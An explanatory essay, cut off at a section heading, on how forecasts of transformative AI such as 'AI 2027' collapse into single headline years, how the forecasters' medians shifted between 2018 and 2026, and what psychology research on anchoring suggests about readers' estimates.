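# Anchoring on forecast dates for transformative AI and the social effects of published timelines

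## Dated forecasts of transformative AI and the meaning of anchoring

People have forecast the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence for decades, and since about 2020 these forecasts have reached a wide public. A careful forecast assigns different probabilities to different years across a range, often several decades wide, but most people remember a single year. That year can affect their own estimates through *anchoring*, the psychological tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it has no bearing on the question. A published date can also influence people for sounder reasons, because its author knows more than they do or because other people are going to act on it. These three effects are hard to tell apart from the outside.

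In 2025, some headlines reduced a wide range of forecast dates to a single year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described step by step how AI might overtake human beings within about three years. The scenario drew on a set of forecasts. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), co-author Eli Lifland estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does everything the company's best engineer does, faster and at lower cost. One method gave a middle estimate of 2027 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. A second gave 2028, with a range from 2025 to some time after 2050. Headlines such as The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* followed. A student who saw that headline might turn down a five-year doctorate because it would end too late to matter. The student would be planning around 2027, although Lifland's figures gave roughly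 even odds that the superhuman coder would come later than 2027 or 2028, depending on the method, and at least one chance in ten that it would come after 2039. The headline was also about an apocalypse, whereas these estimates were for a superhuman coder, which falls well short of one.

### The terms

Forecasters give dates for different things under similar names. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, traces the term to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The term concerns only consequences, whereas *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive tasks.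 The wording varies a good deal among forecasters, and OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to "most economically valuable work" instead of cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, the US government has adopted "super intelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence in general, so the word now needs to be read with some care.

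Changes in a question's wording can move the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Dates also depend on whether the forecaster means the first appearance of a capability, perhaps inside a single company, or the point when its effects show up in the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

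A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, expressed in full as a probability distribution over years. People often summarize it with either the *median date*, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, or the *modal year*, the single most likely year. The median is usually later than the mode because AI that does not yet exist cannot arrive in the past but might arrive a century from now, so the distribution rises to an early peak and then declines slowly.

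Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to past 2050. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by 2028, so anyone who reported the forecast as "Kokotajlo says 2028" was naming a year by which Kokotajlo thought it probably would not exist.

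### The dates that became widely known

The oldest dates still in circulation come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. It dated the "singularity", when machine intelligence would have outgrown human intelligence so far as to transform human life, to 2045. Kurzweil gave single years rather than ranges, and was so sure of the first that he had bet $20,000 on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The second date is still used for comparison. TBPN Digest's *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), a short write-up of a discussion of the scenario, presents 2045 as more reasonable and 2027 as aggressive by comparison.

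In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative model. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would need, taking a weighted average of several guesses based on analogies such as the computing capacity of the human brain. Cotra then projected how much computation developers would be able to pay for each year, counting better algorithms as extra computation. The forecast date is the year in which that supply reaches the amount needed. Cotra's median was around 2050, with a good deal of probability on the 2030s and 2040s.

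Cotra admitted to "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and this was the input that turned out to be wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, rechecks the numbers. Cotra had expected computation, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies the total by roughly 370,000 and the second by about 20 billion. With the corrected figures, a later version of the model gives 2030. Cotra had personally moved to 2040 by 2022, and people later disputed how much the original 2050 date had influenced Open Philanthropy's grants. The 2020 model's range was also too narrow to make up for much of the error, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now takes as current.

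Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to make 2027 a well-known forecast date for AGI when he published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the essay, AGI means a model that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The essay called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which one reader can take as 20% and another as 70%. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* lists the phrase alongside other people's forecasts.

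*AI 2027* came out ten months later with the same year in its title. But its authors have since added a note that 2027 was their modal year and their medians were later. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Heads of AI companies have named some of the earliest years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he added "almost certainly no later than 2030". Elon Musk has predicted AGI by the end of 2026, which is now less than a month away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more cautious, giving AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, placed Anthropic and OpenAI at the bullish extreme in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), with 2027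 for Anthropic and 2028 for OpenAI. OpenAI's date was more a target than a prediction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might fail.

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and *AI 2027* all named 2027, but for different events. Aschenbrenner forecast a machine that could do an AI researcher's job, Amodei a machine smarter than almost everybody at almost everything, and *AI 2027* a sequence from superhuman programmers to superintelligence.

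### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later during 2025 and has moved them earlier during 2026. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that companies would rather keep than their human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their threshold is roughly the point at which a company would rather use AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team with no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

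Their main evidence was an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's researchers judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own model forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%.

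Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The article's headline had superintelligence arriving perhaps "as soon as next year". This is another way of picking one year from a range, using the early end rather than the median or the mode.

Larger and more mixed groups give later dates. Metaculus is a website that collects volunteers' forecasts and scores them against what happens. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 nearly 2,000 forecasts on the site averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 the site's median was about 2070. Metaculus counts a system as AGI when it meets four set conditions, which Sarma and colleagues consider a lower bar than many common definitions. The February figures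 also predate METR's estimate and the autumn's other events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century", which is a large effect but not necessarily a second Industrial Revolution.

### Three reasons for moving towards a published date

A reader who would otherwise have guessed 2045 for AGI might see a forecast of 2027 and guess 2036 instead. The estimate has moved nine years, half the distance to the forecast. The size of this shift doesn't show what caused it.

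The reader may have anchored on 2027. Perhaps it was the first year that came to mind, and the reader adjusted too little from it or thought mostly about ways it could turn out to be right. Anchoring in this sense is a bias because a number can pull an estimate toward it even if it carries no information.

The reader may instead have deferred. *Deference* means adopting another person's estimate because that person is thought to know more. It is often good reasoning, but how far to defer depends on the other person's record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters, the people with the best results on geopolitical questions, and the general public had both expected much too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were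 slightly too optimistic, as events they had said were six months away took between six and eighteen months. Moving towards the leaders' dates in early 2025 was therefore defensible. However, Todd's comparison rests largely on near-term measures such as benchmarks and revenue, and a good record on those is weaker support for a date for AGI.

Anyone who defers to Lifland's judgement ought to adopt Lifland's range as well as the middle of it, though this is easy to overlook. Someone who remembers only "2027" has kept the least informative part of the forecast.

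The last reason is *coordination*, which may not change the reader's beliefs. Suppose a researcher expects AGI around 2045 but knows that grant reviewers are planning around 2027. The reviewers will favor a two-year project over a ten-year one, so the researcher proposes the two-year project. The published date matters to the researcher only because others have seen it and will act on it, and the proposal would make sense even if the researcher knew the date was wrong.

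An experimenter could separate the three by changing one thing at a time:

- **The number.** Tell the participants that a random draw picked the year, then show half of them 2027 and the other half 2060. If the first half still give earlier dates for AGI, that is anchoring, because they had nothing to learn from the draw.
- **The source.** Show everybody 2027, but attribute it to a forecaster with a strong record for one half and to a random draw for the other. Any extra movement in the first half is deference.
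- **The audience.** Keep the year and the source fixed. Tell one half that nobody else will see the date, and the other half that their colleagues, rivals and funders have all seen it. Then ask both when they expect AGI and when they mean to finish their current project. If the second answer moves and the first stays put, the cause is coordination.

Outside the laboratory nobody controls these conditions, and people's dates can also move together because they have all read the same news. Lifland's group and Sentinel have both come down to 2027 or 2028, but both could have used METR's estimate, so their agreement alone doesn't show that either followed the other. It helps a little to check whether an estimate moved after new evidence came out or only after somebody else published a date. Revisions help more, because a reader who was deferring to Kokotajlo should have moved to a later date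 during 2025 and an earlier one during 2026, as Kokotajlo did. Someone who stayed at 2027 throughout, with no independent grounds for it, was holding on to the number itself or following what other people were doing about it.

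## How a range of dates becomes one year: the case of "AI 2027"

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median forecasts for AGI were later than 2027. Yet 2027 became the project's name and most of what people remember about it. This is partly because several different years can fairly summarize a lopsided range of dates, and those years can be far apart. The other reasons are how the team wrote the story and chose its title, and how newspapers later compared forecasts.

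### Mode, median and mean

The gap between the summaries is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose that on 1 April 2025 a forecaster gives a probability distribution for T, the waiting time until AGI. Let the distribution be *lognormal*, which means that the logarithm of T follows the ordinary bell curve. This gives the early peak and slow decline of a typical AI timeline. Two numbers fix the distribution, the median m and the spread σ. The probability density at time t is

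f(t) = exp(−(ln t − ln m)² / 2σ²) / (tσ√(2π))

The mode is the value of t at which this curve peaks. Setting the derivative of ln f(t) with respect to ln t to zero gives −1 − (ln t − ln m)/σ² = 0, so ln t = ln m − σ² at the peak. With a median of five years and σ = 1, the summaries are as follows.

| Summary | Formula | Waiting time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | m·exp(−σ²) | 1.84 years | February 2027 |
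| Median | m | 5 years | April 2030 |
| Mean | m·exp(σ²/2) | 8.24 years | mid-2033 |

This illustration, which is not the *AI 2027* team's model, shows how one forecaster could truthfully give 2027, 2030 or 2033 as "the" date without changing their mind.

In this example, 2027 is the most likely single year, but it has only about 13% of the probability, compared with about 12% for 2026 and 11% for 2028. The forecaster thinks there is a 28% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2027, and a 13% chance that it will still not exist at the end of 2040.

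If a forecaster keeps the median at April 2030 but becomes less certain, raising σ from 1 to 1.2, the mode moves earlier, from February 2027 to June 2026, while the mean moves later, to mid-2035. A headline that reported only the mode would present this as greater urgency, even though nothing has happened to make AGI look closer.

### Why medians do not add up

*AI 2027* describes a series of milestones in which AI automates coding, then automates AI research, and then becomes superintelligent. Adding up the median wait for each stage usually gives too early a date if the waits are long-tailed.

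If each of two independent stages has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each stage is two years, but the median for the total is twelve years rather than four. Both stages take two years only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and in the other 64% of cases at least one takes ten. Means, unlike medians, do add up, at 5.2 years per stage and 10.4 overall.

The medians would also add up if the two stages always ran fast or slow together. Lifland expects them largely to do so, because quick automation of coding would suggest that AI progress takes less computation and research than expected, and the later stages should then go quickly too. But the link is imperfect, so the medians in Lifland's own figures don't add up.

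Lifland gave those figures in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), an AI safety research podcast. The episode came out in August 2026 but was recorded months earlier, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and before the team's April forecast update, so the figures reflect Lifland's views in early 2026. At that point Lifland's median was 2032 for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and 2035 for AGI, meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Although these medians are three years apart, Lifland's median for the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years. Adding 1.25 years to 2032 would therefore put Lifland's AGI median in 2033, nearly two years too early, while subtracting one median from the other would make the transition Lifland expected seem much slower than it was.

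### How the year got into the title

The team began the first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long projects with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such projects might be enough. By February 2025 that median had moved to 2028. Lifland's median started at 2038 and was 2031 at publication.

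The story kept its original dates. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the scenario's computing figures fairly easily, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have been "a pretty large amount of work". The detailed timelines forecast also came late in the project, so it mostly served to explain the team's reasoning for a story that already existed.

Unlike a forecast, a story has to commit to a date, and its writers also have to decide what "most likely" means. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. A writer who chose the most likely development every month would therefore produce an improbably calm history. The team tried to avoid this and aimed for a story that was as plausible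 as possible at its level of detail. They never meant its most specific parts to be likely. Lifland recalled giving the AI's exact goals in the story a probability of something like 10% or 20%.

The team wrote two endings, partly because it worried that a single ending would make it look overconfident. In one, the companies race ahead and AI kills most people in 2030. In the other, they slow down enough to keep AI on humanity's side. But the endings branch only after most of the events of 2027, so they convey the team's uncertainty about the outcome but not about the timing.

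The title was a separate decision, and the team held an internal vote on it. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", named after "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post by Kokotajlo that had held up well. The second was "Crunchtime 2027" and the third "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Kokotajlo had originally ranked the superintelligence title higher, but was persuaded by colleagues that the name should be short and include "27". In hindsight, Kokotajlo thinks only the third choice would have been better than "AI 2027". Its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year.

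People who follow AI forecasting have since argued about the name online. One critic thought it would attract attention in the short term but hurt the wider field's credibility in 2027. Others disliked it as hype, and Saffron Huang worried that presenting such a future as a prediction could help bring it about. Defenders replied that no other title would have drawn as many readers, and that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been misleading because the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on that subject. They also argued that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, so that everyone can see if they were wrong. One commenter doubted that the name mattered much, reasoning that nobody would complain about it if AI had plainly transformed things by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would hardly have helped otherwise.

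This last argument holds for the team's reputation, but it leaves out what readers took from the name in the meantime. Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped focus many people on the date, more than the team had expected. Lifland thought many had moved in the right direction, towards taking early arrival seriously. Some had fixed on exactly 2027, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. The team added its note about modal years to the scenario's foreword on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

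### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several newspapers covered the team's new forecasting model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out the team's objections. The team also listed articles in The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and said The Washington Post had some of the same faults.

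One complaint was that The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied the team was confident about 2027. Inc's headline did imply this, by claiming Kokotajlo had predicted that AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". The headline also misstated the story itself, in which people survive until 2030.

The team also complained that reporters had compared the *mode* of its old forecast with the central date in its new one. Several articles credited Kokotajlo with a date that came from Lifland's settings. Visitors to the model's website could choose the inputs, but the default results were for Lifland, who usually forecasts later dates than Kokotajlo. The site labeled them as Lifland's, but reporters associated the project mainly with Kokotajlo.

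These mix-ups greatly change the size of the revision. The calculation below uses the AGI forecasts of April 2025 and January 2026, and treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | From | To | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with Kokotajlo's mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
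| Kokotajlo's mode with Kokotajlo's median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with Lifland's median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

The team has an obvious interest in looking consistent, and it deserves some of the blame. It admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. The website's default date came from running the model once with every input set to its median. A true median would be the middle result of many runs with randomly drawn inputs, and the team says the two can differ significantly. It has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

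The forecast moved mainly because the forecasters had changed their method, though "delays" also suggests that AI had disappointed. The new model pushed the team's median for full coding automation back by roughly three to five years, and AI Futures Project attributed most of this to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) did find that AI had progressed more slowly than in the scenario, at about 65% of its pace, later revised to about 75%.

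### The revisions from 2018 to 2026

AI Futures Project also published a history of both men's medians, which the table below combines with the team's 2026 updates. "TED-AI" stands for top-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team defines AGI this way, though some of the older statements used looser definitions.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
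|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070, human–machine intelligence parity (inferred) | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050, human-level machine intelligence (inferred) | 2041, "weakly general AI" (some time in 2020) |
| November 2020 | 2030, "point of no return" | No record |
| 2021 | 2029, AGI | 2060, transformative AI |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December, AGI | 2050, transformative AI |
| November 2023 | 2027, AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | No record |
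| January 2024 | 2027, AGI | 2038, AGI |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027, AGI | 2032, AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028, AGI | 2031, AGI |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029, AGI | 2033, AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030, AGI | 2035, AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030, TED-AI | January 2035, TED-AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, automated coder; about mid-2029, TED-AI | Mid-2030, automated coder; about mid-2033, TED-AI |
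| August 2026 | End of 2028, superhuman AI researcher | Little change from April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo never stated the medians of 2070 and 2050 in the early rows. Lifland estimated them roughly from Kokotajlo's 30% and 40% chances of human-level AI by 2040. The apparent 20-year drop during 2020 also coincides with a change of milestone, from human-level AI to the point when people can no longer alter the outcome. Some of the drop may be real, but readers can't tell from the table how much.

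A forecaster's median would drift later even if they learned nothing except that AGI had not arrived yet. In the lognormal example, nine months without AGI rule out the earliest dates and move the median about two months later. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, so nearly all of that shift was a change of view.

The reasons for the revisions vary a lot. Lifland moved to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly, as far as Lifland could remember, because of time spent around people who expected AGI sooner. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited new METR measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time for that length from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the bar for an automated coder, from tasks that take a person three years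 to tasks that take one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That second change is a judgement about what an automated coder needs, and other forecasters could easily disagree with it.

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added a simpler method that starts from "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. An automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, a gain of 19. Increasing the gain from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028.

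Small changes in the inputs shift this date a lot. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at 4, and their answers implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. The same calculation gives May 2027 with those figures. Kokotajlo thought the employees were probably too optimistic, and settled on five months partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

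Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave similar dates to two others, one based on task length and one based on company revenue. The agreement is a little reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been "subconsciously biased" toward confirming their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

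### The return to 2027

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason the team's forecast returned to 2027 in November. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change of forecast, describes the evidence. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. It found that the models' combined score on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

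The inference from this measurement to a date has some weak points. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. METR also ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used also depends on METR's guess of 80% for AI's share, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives less than 1.1 at the bottom of METR's speed-up range and about 2.5 at the top.

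Lifland and colleagues then used the speed-up to estimate, in several ways, when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending the trend in employees' reported productivity gave mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, had a median of February 2027, but the date moved later when they also required the simulations to match progress in May. Most of the methods gave dates in 2027, but they all started from similar evidence about one company.

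The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The team did not make this clear before August. Some members had been assuming it, although the published material implied that they were not. To get an overall probability, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, which is slightly worse than even, although the assumptions about the technology have not changed.

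The team's own subtitle for the post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", left out both the condition and the probability. Critics shortened the forecast as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, correctly reported a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, but then summed it up as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. This summary dropped the probability, which was centred on even odds, and replaced TED-AI with a higher milestone. The team counts an AI as superintelligent only if its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median one.

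Tadepalli's main objection, which doesn't depend on the shorthand, is that METR's evidence is about AI speeding up AI research, which people who expect AGI late often accept could happen. They doubt the next step because they think AI will still struggle to get the data it needs in other fields, and METR's report has no evidence on that. This is a good reason to treat the superhuman researcher and TED-AI as separate forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put even the superhuman researcher at somewhat under 50% for 2027, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz advised distrusting any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

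### What clearer reporting would show

A clear report would start with the full distribution, or at least a median and an 80% range, and would compare forecasts using the same milestone and statistic. It would also name the forecaster and any conditions on the forecast. In January 2026, readers of such a report could have learned that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later, that his most likely year had moved one year later, and that his 80% range was more than two decades wide.

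Early in the year, Kokotajlo put the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 at about 20%, as Lifland recalled on AXRP. In the November update, the authors' estimates ranged from 35% to 65%, assuming no substantial slowdown. That is a big increase in nine or ten months, but even the highest estimate leaves a 35% chance that 2027 will end without TED-AI.

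## How an anchor shifts a person's estimate

Psychologists have studied anchoring for about fifty years, mostly with general-knowledge questions such as the length of a river. They can produce the effect fairly reliably but still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for AI forecasts because each explanation predicts something different about a person who has just read a forecast of 2027.

### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

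In the best-known experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

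In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a way to measure such effects. They first put their questions to a calibration group that saw no anchors. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that the anchors were about equally extreme for every question. The *anchoring index* compares how far apart the answers are with how far apart the anchors were:

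index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36.

The anchoring index can also be calculated for dates. In a hypothetical experiment, one group is asked whether AGI will arrive before or after 2027, another is asked the same question about 2060, and then everyone gives their own date. If the first group's median answer is 2032 and the second's is 2045, the index is the 13-year gap between the medians divided by the 33-year gap between the anchors, or about 0.39.

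The index doesn't show which anchor had more effect, but comparing each group with the calibration group does. If people who saw no date said 2040, then the 2027 anchor moved its group's estimate 8 of a possible 13 years (0.62), while the 2060 anchor moved its group's estimate only 5 of a possible 20 (0.25). In Jacowitz and Kahneman's real data, students who saw no anchor put the length of the Mississippi at 800 miles. The median was 300 miles after an anchor of 70 and 1,500 after an anchor of 2,000. This gives an overall index of 0.62, with the low anchor having slightly more effect relative to its distance from 800. Nobody can calculate an index for *AI 2027* this way, because no comparable group of readers saw a scenario called "AI 2060" instead.

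Tversky and Kahneman also thought that anchoring makes people's ranges too narrow. People asked for a low and a high value tend to start from their best guess and move too little in both directions. In most of the studies they reviewed, about 30% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In another test, one group named values that they thought were 90% likely to be too high, or 90% likely to be too low, which is odds of 9 to 1. A second group saw those values and stated the odds themselves, and their median answer was only 3 to 1. A person who has settled on 2032 for AGI may well put too narrow a range around it.

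### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. The starting point can be a number that people produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. The groups presumably differed because the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there.

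In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2001) found the clearest signs of adjustment when people came up with the anchor themselves. For example, someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work forward. In these cases people described adjusting, and they stayed closer to the anchor when told to nod while answering than when told to shake their heads. Neither result appeared when the experimenters supplied the anchor. In a later paper, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, they found that people stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one.

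Applied to AI, this account predicts that people stop adjusting when they reach the edge of their plausible range closest to the anchor. A person who finds anything from 2031 to 2055 plausible would move forward from an anchor of 2027 and stop near 2031, or move back from an anchor of 2060 and stop near 2055. People who know less have a wider plausible range, so the anchor affects their estimates more. The account is less helpful when the anchor already seems plausible, as 2027 now does to many people, because they have no obvious reason to adjust.

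People may also dislike adjustments that feel extreme. In one experiment in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), people were less likely to move at least 6 units from the anchor when the limit was 6 than when it was 15. If that carries over to AI, a reader whose colleagues argue about 2027 or 2029 might feel that 2045 is extreme, whatever the evidence for it.

If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no detectable effect of time pressure in any of them. They concluded that the current version of the model is wrong, though they suspect that people may adjust back and forth rather than in one direction.

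### Selective recall

A rival explanation is that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind evidence that fits the anchor. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, people may picture the river running the length of the United States, and they still have that picture in mind when they make their own estimate. Strack and Mussweiler tested this in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) with questions about the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral. For example, they asked some participants whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. They then asked half the participants to estimate its height and half to estimate its width.

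If the number alone caused the effect, the effect should have been about the same size whether or not the dimension changed. But the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates were 1.75 standard deviations apart when the dimension stayed the same, and only 0.24 apart when it changed. The study had just 32 participants, eight in each condition, and later tests have not supported the theory. Harris and colleagues looked for one of its key results in five experiments in 2019 and didn't find it. The replication database behind FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring* lists that attempt as a failure.

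If anchors work through selective recall, a scenario should be a stronger anchor than a bare number. Someone who wonders whether AGI could arrive by 2027 will think of fast-improving coding agents and company spending, and *AI 2027* adds a month-by-month story of how it might happen. They should also be able to name more reasons for early arrival than for late. The effect should weaken if the next question is about something else, such as when AI will cause mass unemployment, because the same reasons apply less well.

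### A distorted scale

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use numbers without changing their view of the thing they are estimating. After someone has thought about the weight of a raccoon, 1,000 pounds seems enormous, so they give a lower figure for a giraffe without imagining a smaller giraffe. Similarly, 2045 may look very late to someone who has just considered 2027. If they think AGI is "a fairly long way off", they might write 2037 instead of 2045. On this account, their answers to questions without numbers, such as whether to begin a long degree, shouldn't change. A date for a similar technology should shift their estimate nearly as much as a date for AGI, and the effect should fade once they have thought about other years.

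Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested whether the effect fades. The 512 participants compared each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, with a random number of metres between 1 and 1,000 from an on-screen slot machine. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Those questions should have reset the scale, but going from the lowest anchor to the highest still raised estimates by about 234 metres, equivalent to an index of about 0.23. The anchor for the previous object had no clear effect. This is good evidence that scale distortion isn't the main cause, although people may have remembered the anchors or formed an estimate during the comparison.

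This evidence does not support any of the three theories well. The theories may also be compatible, since a person can recall one-sided evidence and then adjust too little from the number it suggests.

### How well the effect replicates

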